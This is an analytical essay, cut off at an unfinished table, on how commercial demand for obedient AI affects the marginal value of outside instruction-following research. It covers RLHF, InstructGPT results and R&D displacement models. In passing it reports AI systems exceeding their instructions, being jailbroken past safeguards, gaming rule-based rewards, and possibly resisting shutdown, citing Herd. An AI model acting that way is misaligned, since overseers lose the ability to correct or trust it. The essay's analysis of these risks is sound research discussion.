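# Commercial incentives and the marginal value of instruction-following alignment research

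## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research aims to get artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. A large part of the field is instruction-following research, which tries to make a system reliably do what its user or operator intends by an instruction. Companies that sell AI have a reason to pay for this research, because customers will stop paying for a system they cannot rely on. This raises the question, for philanthropists, governments and researchers who want to make AI safer, of how much one more dollar or year of instruction-following research adds when companies would do much of the work anyway.

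A foundation with $10 million to spend could pay a university group to develop training methods that make AI models better at following long, complicated instructions. Or it could fund research on whose interests AI systems should serve, including what an assistant owes to people other than its user and how to weigh people's conflicting wishes. The sum is realistic, since in September 2026 Humanity AI (2026), an initiative led by ten philanthropies, offered US nonprofits $10 million for projects in which workers, students, artists and others help to decide how AI develops. Its executive director, Beth Goldberg, contrasted AI "built for individuals and enterprises" with technology that people design together in the public interest.

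The case for spending the money on whose interests AI should serve runs as follows.

1. Reliable obedience sells.
2. Companies therefore fund research that makes AI systems reliably obedient.
3. Outside money for the same research mostly replaces company money, because a company that gets a result free does not have to pay for it.
4. Questions about whose interests AI should serve have no buyer, so companies leave them largely alone.
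5. Outside money therefore does more good on those questions than on instruction-following.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made most of this argument in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that making a system do what a person wants is "not going to be neglected" because it is so profitable. He expected people to neglect work that is "both hard and not profitable", such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. Baumann (2018), in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, had already predicted that economic incentives would push companies towards systems that broadly do what their operators intend. Baumann put the chance of success at about 90 percent, or 80 percent after accounting for more pessimistic views, and took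 this as support for moral advocacy and policy work. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, judged from the behavior of existing models that AI systems were already getting better at following their developers' intent, and proposed turning to problems such as animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds.

All of this reasoning is about marginal value, the good that one more unit of money or effort does given what others are already doing. Marginal value can be tiny even when total value is enormous. Good brakes save many lives, but a donation to a carmaker's brake department probably saves none. The foundation therefore has to estimate the counterfactual impact of its grant, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Neglectedness, or how little effort a problem receives relative to what it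 needs, is a rough guide to that impact, because the first people to enter a field usually take the most promising projects. However, a nearly empty field also lacks people to train newcomers or check their results.

### What each step depends on

Better instruction-following increases sales to the extent that customers notice it. A customer notices when an assistant books the wrong flight, but may not notice an invented quotation. One commenter on Garriga-Alonso's essay said he asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long document and received fabricated ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. Another commenter rarely had such trouble and attributed it to incompetence. Whatever the cause, a company earns nothing extra for removing faults that its customers never discover, and it may lose sales if they preferred the faulty answers.

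Whether companies then fund the research depends on how much of the benefit they can keep. A published training method is close to a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Businesses tend to spend too little on public goods because their competitors share the gains. The time horizon also matters. A reply to Baumann's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the profit motive covers only short-term alignment, since a company can make money from a system that rewards and punishments keep well behaved for now, even if the same approach would fail in a much more capable system. If the objection is right, companies will heavily fund some "instruction-following research" but not all of it, and the foundation could look for the neglected part.

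The claim about replacement concerns how companies react to outside research. They might cut their own spending, leave it alone, or raise it because the outside result opened up something new. Economists would call the first reaction crowding out. The displacement rate measures it as the share of each outside dollar that companies offset by spending less on the same work. At an invented rate of 80 percent, the foundation's $10 million would add $2 million of research. The profitability of obedience doesn't determine that rate, because a company may value a line of research highly and still have more good projects than people to carry them out.

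The premise that value questions have no buyer is safer in a weaker form, which is that they have few buyers, and those buyers may prefer some answers to others. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), distinguishes consumer demand from "governance demand", meaning social and political pressure for technology to have or avoid certain effects on society. Such pressure can make a company pay for things that none of its customers requested. Companies also do some work on value questions already. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* (2026) points to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which both describe how models should behave, but still finds that AI character gets far too little attention.

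Even if all of this holds, the conclusion requires two further assumptions: that money can produce progress on value questions, and that this progress matters roughly as much as progress on obedience. The second assumption looks weaker the harder alignment turns out to be. In a comment exchange under *AI character is a big deal*, one participant defended work on the character of AI systems "under the assumption that alignment will be not too difficult", while the other thought alignment quite hard and considered buying more time the better use of effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports a similar warning from the alignment researcher Jan Leike that a solvable problem still needs people to do the work of solving it. The same article cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considers risk from misaligned AI "very elastic to how much people try". That is a reason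 to fund more work on control, but only where the money raises total effort, which it does not do if companies cut back by as much as the foundation gives.

### Perfect obedience and harm to others

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI assistant to write and post fifty convincing fake customer reviews criticizing the café across the street. The assistant writes them in fifty different voices, posts them over several weeks and tells the owner honestly what it did. It has followed the owner's instructions perfectly. But the café loses business and its potential customers lose a source of honest information, and none of them had any part in the exchange.

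More obedience would not have helped the café. Instruction-following, as researchers mean it, already goes well beyond literal compliance. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, compares the ideal system to a good employee who, when told to raise sales of one product, doesn't take them from the firm's other product, and who checks with the boss before doing anything drastic. Such a system picks up more and more of what its operator wants, but it gives weight to other people only as far as the operator does. Herd regards this as part of the appeal for developers, who can build such a system without first settling what human values are, and expects them to try it first for that reason.

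Value questions concern what AI systems should aim at or respect beyond the wishes of whoever is instructing them, and how to weigh conflicting interests. Korinek and Balwit (2022) make nearly the same distinction in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system has "direct alignment" when its goals fit those of its operator, and "social alignment" when they fit the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. They give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he sees the polarization and carries on, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The software and the damage are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the system's behavior alone which kind of research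 would have prevented the harm.

Economists call the café's loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale and so is not reflected in its price. Critch's example in the interview is pollution. Alice drives to work and gets there on time, while the harm from her exhaust is spread over everyone, so she bears very little of it. Externalities can also be good, as when an AI tool helps scientists make discoveries worth far more to society than its developer earns from the tool.

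Korinek and Balwit do not recommend eliminating all externalities, since a system that creates a great deal of wealth but puts some people out of work may still be worth having. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the gains against the losses. A rule that adds up everyone's well-being with equal weight can favor the system even when a rule that considers only the worst-off person counts against it. Better instruction-following would help a system apply whichever rule people chose, but it would not determine which rule they should choose.

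### How developers train a model to obey

The best-known method of instruction-following research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the main way developers adjusted large language models before release. Developers start with a model that has learned from a huge collection of writing to continue text, but has no particular tendency to answer questions or carry out requests. They then often proceed in three steps.

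1. People write demonstrations, which are examples of good answers to requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. From these comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means odds of about seven to one. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.
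3. The model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning changes the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from where it started, which discourages it from finding strange answers that score well for no good reason.

Casper and colleagues count the steps differently, leaving out the demonstrations and treating collecting human feedback as a separate step.

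This procedure doesn't determine what people should prefer. A model asked for fifty persuasive fake reviews will learn to write them or to decline politely, depending on which response raters reward. Somebody has to choose the raters and write their instructions. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgments, and about half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Research on making models fit the feedback more closely therefore belongs with instruction-following, while what the feedback should reward and whose preferences should count are value questions, even when the same team works on both.

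### Worthless, redundant or harmful

People who doubt the worth of outside instruction-following research may be claiming that the work is worthless, that it is valuable but would happen anyway, or that it does harm. All three claims appear in Critch's writing on preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, which includes the reward models of RLHF. He gave the field 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 1 in 2020, and forecast 0 for 2030. He also argued that progress in alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties about their use. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and a reader can accept any one of the three judgments while rejecting the others.

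The low score for helpfulness rests on Critch's view that disasters will come mostly from the interaction of many systems and institutions, each doing what its owner wants. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed in the comments on Critch's post. He wrote that very competent AI systems might end up pursuing things that nobody wants, and that this is less likely if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do. How much companies spend is irrelevant to this dispute, because if obedience does nothing to prevent disasters, the foundation should not fund research on it for that purpose even when no company will.

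The claim that the work would happen anyway is about what companies will do, and someone can believe it while valuing the work very highly. Someone who believes it should want the foundation to step in as soon as companies lose interest. The claim also has different implications for how researchers spend their time than for how donors spend their money. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch distinguished areas that need more ideas from areas that are productive places to be, and he encouraged people to take jobs in alignment if the work would teach them to think about larger risks.

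The charge of harm depends on what companies do with a more reliable system. Critch assumed that they release a product once its reliability passes a fixed level, in which case research mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that they weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case research also makes products better at release. Critch thought research on reliability did little directly for humanity's long-term prospects, but he was not telling people to be afraid of it.

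Doubters cannot consistently argue that the grant is both completely redundant and harmful. If companies would have reached the same result on the same day without the foundation's $10 million, the grant did not speed up any release, and the foundation lost only the chance to spend the money better. The grant can do harm only if it adds something, and anyone who believes it does must also count whatever good the addition does.

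## How demand for obedient AI turns into company research

A business that hands work to an AI assistant pays for the assistant's mistakes. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, describes a trial in which Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. The model told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist and offered a 25 percent discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. A shop owner using this model would soon see the loss in the accounts, and could complain to the supplier or switch to another. A supplier that expects to lose customers over such faults has a reason to spend money on fixing them.

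AI suppliers lose business to each other over quality. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office software until it found that Claude was better with Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations. Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Neither case separates obedience from other qualities, though. To handle a spreadsheet well, a model must both understand the request and be skilled with spreadsheets, and a buyer has no reason to ask which of the two a model lacks.

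The supplier may also spend the money on something other than research. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a sales page for businesses, offered controls that restrict the model to approved websites and applications, and settings that can require approval before it does anything consequential. These controls limit the damage from a misread instruction but do not make the model better at reading instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model also credits changes in training, from the choice of text for the earliest stage to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Customers' demand for reliability pays for both kinds of work, but only the changes in training resemble the instruction-following research a foundation would fund.

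### InstructGPT

OpenAI showed early on that such research could pay. Its largest language model, GPT-3, often did not do what people asked. When researchers asked it for a short story in French about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a set of models that did write the story.

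OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers for another 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was efficient because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. Most of these customers were trying out OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their requests. Because these requests became training data, what customers wanted influenced the research directly, even if they never complained.

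The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21 percent against 41 percent) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text.

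Tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) The InstructGPT figure excludes contractors' pay and experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues reported that the total cost was still a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. A company could act on that conclusion for commercial reasons alone, especially since smaller models are also cheaper to run.

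OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The public collections leaned towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. OpenAI knew this from its customers' requests, whereas a university group would have had to guess.

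The contractors were not the customers, however, and had to infer from each prompt what its writer wanted. They were also told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and the model became better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When asked to complete sentences in a maximally biased and offensive way, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

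### When obedience costs performance

The tuning made GPT-3 worse at some other tasks. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, without worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, some unanswerable (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
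| Questions that need reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows a partial remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the model to keep predicting the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. This recovered most of the loss in translation and raised the HellaSwag score above its original level, but recovered little of the loss on DROP. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size failed to restore the scores.

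Losses like these are an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, because buyers would have reason to prefer the unaligned but more capable model. Whether the tax matters to a buyer depends on how they use the model. A customer who wanted advertising copy in 2022 got a much better product and had little use for the skills that DROP measures. OpenAI repaired the loss by mixing in the original text, but this made little difference to the preferences of the contractors who judged its product.

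For that customer, the alignment tax was negative because alignment made the model more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as the main example of this effect. RLHF made models' answers less toxic and also made models much better at the tasks people gave them, so even companies with little interest in safety had to adopt it to stay competitive. The essay cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that this training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. If researchers found techniques that both prevented catastrophes and improved products, competition would lead companies to adopt them without any law or donation.

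Commenters on the essay objected that it combined two effects of RLHF. Raters usually reward answers for being both helpful and harmless. One commenter argued that if raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably become more capable still, so training for harmlessness reduces capability and the gains from helpfulness hide the loss. The reply was that refusals are a small part of the difference between a tuned model such as GPT-4 and its untuned version. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a company could drop the refusals and keep nearly all of the improvement.

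Another commenter pointed out that a technique can improve a product and still be a worse use of money than something else the company could have funded. For example, if $1 million of alignment work raises a product's quality by five points and $1 million of extra computing raises it by eight, choosing the alignment work leaves the product three points worse than it could have been. The InstructGPT results suggest that alignment was the better investment in 2022, but companies have to repeat the comparison for each new technique.

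The most important objection for donors is about which systems the alignment tax applies to. Alignment work may make AI products more useful on average, while a safe version of a very powerful future system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay's writers accepted this. Customers will pay for alignment as long as it improves what they buy, but that doesn't guarantee they will pay for the part that makes a powerful system safe.

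Companies already bear some costs of this kind. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for exemptions. Some business customers may welcome the monitoring, since it can also catch an agent that exceeds its instructions in their own systems. But a biologist with an innocent question gets a worse answer for the same subscription, so that customer's demand cannot explain the safeguard.

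### Obedience as a selling point

By 2025 companies were advertising obedience. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's Americas business and used to lead its sales, told Kahn that many customers chose Claude because they trusted it to work. "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" she asked, adding that this shouldn't set suppliers apart but currently did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want. His sister Daniela Amodei, its president, told students in May 2026 that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). She also described a tension between customers' desire to get new models quickly and Anthropic's decision to hold one back over cybersecurity risks.

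These people are selling a product, so their remarks are weak evidence that it is safe but better evidence of what buyers want to hear. OpenAI made a similar pitch for GPT-6 Astra, promising "stronger adherence to human intent and authorization". It tested the model on difficult office tasks in which an AI system might reveal confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra caused unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 percent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI designed the test, and the sales page gives only relative figures. An 89 percent reduction could be a drop from 10 percent of tasks to 1.1 percent or from 1 percent to 0.11 percent, and a bank deciding whether to give the model access to its records would want to know which. Still, OpenAI evidently expects customers to care about unauthorized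 actions, since it compares its model with a named competitor's on them.

Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 with testers' reports that it was more reliable and showed sharper judgment when working as an agent. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's main results are scores for finished work, such as 51.4 percent on a test of business workflows, up from 31.4 percent for the previous version. They include no separate test of instruction-following. Obedience contributes to the workflow score, since a model can't complete a task it misunderstands, but so do the model's other abilities. It is therefore hard to say how much a company spends on instruction-following, because much of the work is part of making the product better in general.

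Market shares are similarly hard to interpret. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, against 25 percent for OpenAI and about 20 percent for Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. Even if the figures are right, they do not show why customers chose as they did. Kahn attributes much of Anthropic's success to Claude's skill at programming. Anthropic's partnership with Amazon also introduced Claude to many companies that already used Amazon's cloud.

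Independent tests show that AI models still often fail to follow all of a user's instructions. Leading models now score almost perfectly on IFEval, a widely used test with simple requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to real conversations, in which users add requirements as they go and expect the final answer to meet all of them. The best of 14 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement in only 48.4 percent of tasks with program-checked rules, and the average was 25.1 percent. Every task was possible, since a strong model had solved each one at least once in eight attempts. Models did worse as the number of requirements grew, and most succeeded only about a third as often with three requirements as with one. The length of the conversation, between four and ten user turns, made no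 detectable difference. The 14 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a test from the language model developer AI21 Labs, included newer models. They had to write documents to detailed specifications, for instance with one section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each requirement applied to a particular section, but 0.71 when the requirements applied to the whole document, although there were far fewer of them. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had the best overall score at 0.90, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.81. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80, slightly worse than its predecessor. A newer flagship model would be unlikely to do worse on this skill if customers cared intensely about it, so perhaps few of them write specifications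 like these.

The same study shows that adding rules and rewarding compliance isn't enough. If the reward depends only on whether "tournament" appears three times, a model can earn it without writing a decent article, and training on a common set of such checks often encouraged this. Goldstein and colleagues therefore made most of the reward depend on whether each section covers the required content. They also published their 34,258 training examples and the software that generates them, so AI21's competitors can use the work for free.

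### Profit and broader values

Obedient AI is easier to sell than AI with broader values, because people who pay for an assistant want help with their own plans, and few would subscribe to one that spent its time on whatever was best for humanity. Seth Herd considers the profit motive a powerful reason to expect that developers will aim for instruction-following even in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason about anything a person can. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he adds that this approach would also appeal to developers because they stay in charge, can tell the system to stop, and can question it about its goals while it is still weak enough to correct. He does not think building such a system is wise and prefers a pause in development, but he thinks it is safer than trying to give AGI human values.

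Factors other than customer demand also influence products. Search engines leave out some results that users would click on, because of laws and social norms, and AI companies set limits too, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. But a filtered search engine still mostly finds what the user wants. Such limits are compatible with Herd's prediction, since he expects obedience to be the main aim but not the only one.

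A year later, Herd (2025) revised part of this view in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, judging the approach even more likely than before but harder to carry out. He observed that developers were training models towards roughly four objectives at once: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. A model that often ignored its users would probably never reach the market. Current models rarely ignored them, but he suspected that even one failure in a thousand would be far too many for a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

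Some of the problems Herd identified already drive customers away. Training a model to obey more readily can also make it obey people who have no right to instruct it, including those who use "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A business whose assistant reveals company secrets to a stranger will complain, and OpenAI advertises Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks. Herd was also concerned that a system trained to complete its latest instruction might resist being shut down or redirected. That problem is partly commercial too, because an office assistant that would not stop when told would be hard to sell. He suggested giving the system a fixed ranking of standing orders, with shutting down on command at the top, and admitted that this felt like "a clumsy hack".

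Other problems on Herd's list have no obvious customer. If many people each control an obedient AGI, some of them will give it foolish or malicious orders, yet all of them may be satisfied buyers. Herd also worried that a system that remembers its own reasoning could gradually reinterpret a mixture of conflicting goals, with results nobody can predict from its behavior at the time of sale. A company might study that out of caution, but its current sales would give it little reason to.

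### What the buyer must be able to do

Demand leads to research only on faults that buyers notice. Buyers usually notice a deleted file by the next morning, but a dashboard shared with too many people may go unnoticed for months. OpenAI had to build a special test to count such cases. Large buyers can run their own tests. The drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated many models before it built a system around Claude to prepare clinical trial reports. Small firms and private users mostly rely on suppliers' advertising or on published scores that may have little to do with their work.

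The fault must also harm the buyer. If an assistant leaks a company's product plans, the company suffers and has a strong reason to demand a fix. If it leaks the medical records of the company's clients, much of the harm falls on the clients, and the company suffers only if they find out and sue or leave. Sometimes the buyer gains from what harms the user. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. The business would consider a model that did this well reliable.

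Finally, the buyer needs to be able to switch suppliers. The design software company Figma uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for different features, so it can move work between them fairly easily. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, depended heavily on Claude and partly blamed Anthropic when it raised its prices in 2025. In late 2025 most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, but Kahn noted that this could change as models became more alike. Kimi K3's score suggests that downloadable models have caught up on at least one form of instruction-following. That gives buyers more choice but also lets them bargain over price, so suppliers gain less from a small improvement in reliability.

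When every supplier's model has the same fault, buyers gain nothing by switching and can only complain or do without. A company will pay for a fix if it expects to win customers by having one first. How long it keeps those customers depends on how quickly competitors can copy the fix.

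## How company spending changes the value of outside work

An AI company that expects to profit from a fix will usually pay for it. If an outsider publishes the fix first, the company can save that money. The value of the outsider's work then depends largely on what the company does with the savings.

### A model of displacement

Suppose a company can choose among four instruction-following projects, each costing $1 million, and expects them to return 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent a year. It could also spend the money on capabilities research, which makes its models more powerful or useful, at a return of 15 percent. It will fund the first three projects and put the rest of its budget into capabilities. A company that cares only about profit keeps adding to safety research until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities.

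Now a foundation gives a university $1 million. If the university completes the 20 percent project and publishes the result, the company has no reason to repeat it. The best safety project left returns only 10 percent, so the company moves its million to capabilities. This offsets the whole grant, so the displacement rate, *d*, is 1 and the world has no more safety research than before.

The foundation could do better by paying for the 10 percent project, which the company was going to skip. Then *d* is 0 and the whole million buys extra research. It could do better still by funding work that complements the company's own. Suppose the university builds a set of tests that makes the 10 percent project easier and raises its return to 18 percent. The company then funds that project from its capabilities budget, so the foundation's million has brought in another million and *d* is −1.

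Displacement also falls when a company is short of researchers rather than money. Suppose all four projects had looked better than capabilities work from the start, but the company had staff for only three. If a grant paid outside researchers to do one of those three, the company's team could move to the fourth. The company would spend as much on safety as before, and the grant would have added a full project.

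In general, an outside dollar adds 1 − *d* dollars of research. When *d* is positive, it also frees *d* dollars, which the company may spend on capabilities. Let *V* be the good that a dollar of research does if it would not otherwise have happened, and let *h* be the harm that a freed dollar does. The net value of an outside dollar is then

*V*(1 − *d*) − *hd*

At the invented displacement rate of 0.8 from the earlier example, the foundation's $10 million grant adds $2 million of research and frees $8 million. Its net value per dollar is 0.2*V* − 0.8*h*, which is zero when *h* is a quarter of *V* and negative when *h* is larger. The break-even value of *h* falls quickly as displacement rises.

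| Displacement rate | Research added by $10 million | Change in company spending on the same work | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $15 million | up $5 million | none |
| 0 | $10 million | no change | none |
| 0.5 | $5 million | down $5 million | *V* |
| 0.8 | $2 million | down $8 million | 0.25*V* |
| 0.95 | $0.5 million | down $9.5 million | about 0.05*V* |

The top two rows have no break-even level because the grant frees no money. At −0.5, companies move money out of capabilities, which is a further benefit if capabilities spending is harmful.

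### How much harm the freed money does

An estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggests that *h* is small. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she estimated that the world spent roughly 100 times as much on AI as on the practical alignment research she wanted to expand. The percentage increase from an extra dollar is therefore about 100 times as large for that research as for AI spending. If 1 percent more of the research does as much good as 1 percent more AI spending does harm, *h* is a hundredth of *V*. At a displacement rate of 0.8, the benefit is then 0.2*V* and the harm is only 0.008*V*. The harm would cancel the benefit only if companies offset about 99 percent of the grant.

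The ratio is several years old, and a dollar that an AI company spends on capabilities may matter more than an average dollar of AI spending. A published result can also free money at several companies. If three companies would each have spent $1 million to find the same result, a $1 million grant frees $3 million. The world loses no knowledge when they skip the duplicate research, but the harm is three times as large. But companies may not spend all the savings on capabilities, and someone who trusts a particular company to use its money well might count the savings as a benefit.

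Unless *h* is much larger than Cotra's ratio implies, displacement matters mainly because the foundation could have done more good elsewhere. Suppose companies would offset only 10 percent of a grant for research on whose interests AI should serve. Each dollar would then add 90 cents of research there, compared with 20 cents on instruction-following. Leaving *h* aside, instruction-following would be the better grant only if a dollar of added research on it did more than 4.5 times as much good as a dollar of added research on whose interests AI should serve. Some people who think AI systems could escape human control would readily accept that ratio.

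### Evidence from government research

Economists have studied displacement mainly by asking how companies react when governments pay for research and development (R&D). *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical work. Of 33 sets of results, 11 indicated that public money replaced private money on balance. This result was much more common in studies of individual firms and laboratories (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries and countries (2 of 14).

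David and colleagues warned against treating this count as conclusive, partly because the industry and country studies may overstate how much public money encourages company R&D. When a scientific advance opens up a new field, governments and companies both invest in it, so their spending rises together even if neither influences the other. Public money can also raise researchers' pay, as Austan Goolsbee found among American scientists and engineers. Companies that keep the same staff then spend more on R&D without doing more of it.

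Individual estimates vary widely. Scott Wallsten found that grants from a US program for small businesses replaced the firms' own spending dollar for dollar, a displacement rate of 1. Martin Robson found that each federal dollar spent on basic research drew in a dollar of private money, a rate of −1. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed R&D executives about energy research at 25 firms. They found that an extra federal dollar led the firms to spend about 6 cents more of their own money over two years, while a one-dollar cut led them to spend 44 cents less over three. If AI companies reacted similarly, a foundation that stopped funding a line of research could not count on them to replace the money.

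More recent research has moved towards the view that subsidies usually stimulate private R&D rather than crowd it out. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) is a good example, based on defense research. Governments tend to fund promising industries, so it is hard to tell whether companies spend more because of the subsidy or because the industry is promising. Defense budgets help with this problem because they rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, and an increase always benefits aerospace much more than textiles. Moretti and colleagues used these differences to predict how much public money each industry would get, then measured how companies' own spending responded. A 10 percent increase in public R&D led to 5 to 6 percent more private R&D in the same industry or firm. Companies in the same industry abroad also spent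 more.

In a 2020 version of the study, Moretti and colleagues estimated that $3.03 billion of US defense R&D in aerospace in 2002 led companies to spend an additional $1.95 billion of their own, or about 64 cents for each public dollar. This is a displacement rate of −0.64.

Applying the percentages directly to AI safety would be a mistake, because the estimate comes from industries in which governments were major funders. It need not hold where outsiders provide only a small part of the money. Suppose companies spend $1 billion a year on instruction-following research and outsiders spend $50 million. If a 10 percent increase in outside money raised company spending by 5 percent, $5 million from foundations would draw in $50 million from companies, which is an implausibly large return.

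The reasons for crowding in also apply only partly. Public money can help a firm pay for laboratories it then uses for its own projects, and can support research the firm could not get a loan for. A defense contract may also signal that the government will buy the finished product. A grant to a university does none of this for OpenAI or Anthropic. But the university may discover something that makes the companies' own projects more promising, as the tests did in the example above.

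The closest parallel is Andrew Toole's study of how drug companies responded to basic research that the US government funded in universities and other nonprofit institutions. When the accumulated stock of this research was 10 percent larger, the companies spent about 5 percent more on R&D, but only after six to eight years. That is a long delay for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a decade.

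These studies are also hard to apply here because they measure all of a company's R&D. A safety grant could lead an AI company to spend less on instruction-following and much more on capabilities. This would look like successful crowding in if measured by total R&D, but in the model above it would be displacement followed by harm. To estimate *d*, a researcher would need to know what companies spend on the particular work the foundation supports.

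Some of the conditions that encourage displacement probably carry over. Displacement is more likely when qualified researchers are scarce, because a grant may pay someone to work at a university who would otherwise have done similar work at a company. Over several years the effect can reverse as universities train more people. David and colleagues noted that public agencies tend to choose projects with good commercial prospects because they want a high success rate, and companies might have funded those projects anyway. A foundation that judges its grants by how soon companies adopt the results has the same incentive.

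On this evidence, companies are unlikely to offset nearly all spending on broad university research. The evidence gives much less reason for optimism about spending on a particular training method that a company was about to develop itself.

### One person or many

Andrew Critch has a low opinion of preference learning only partly because of displacement. He also scored nine other areas of AI research, five of which are useful comparisons.

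| Research area | People and AI systems involved | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
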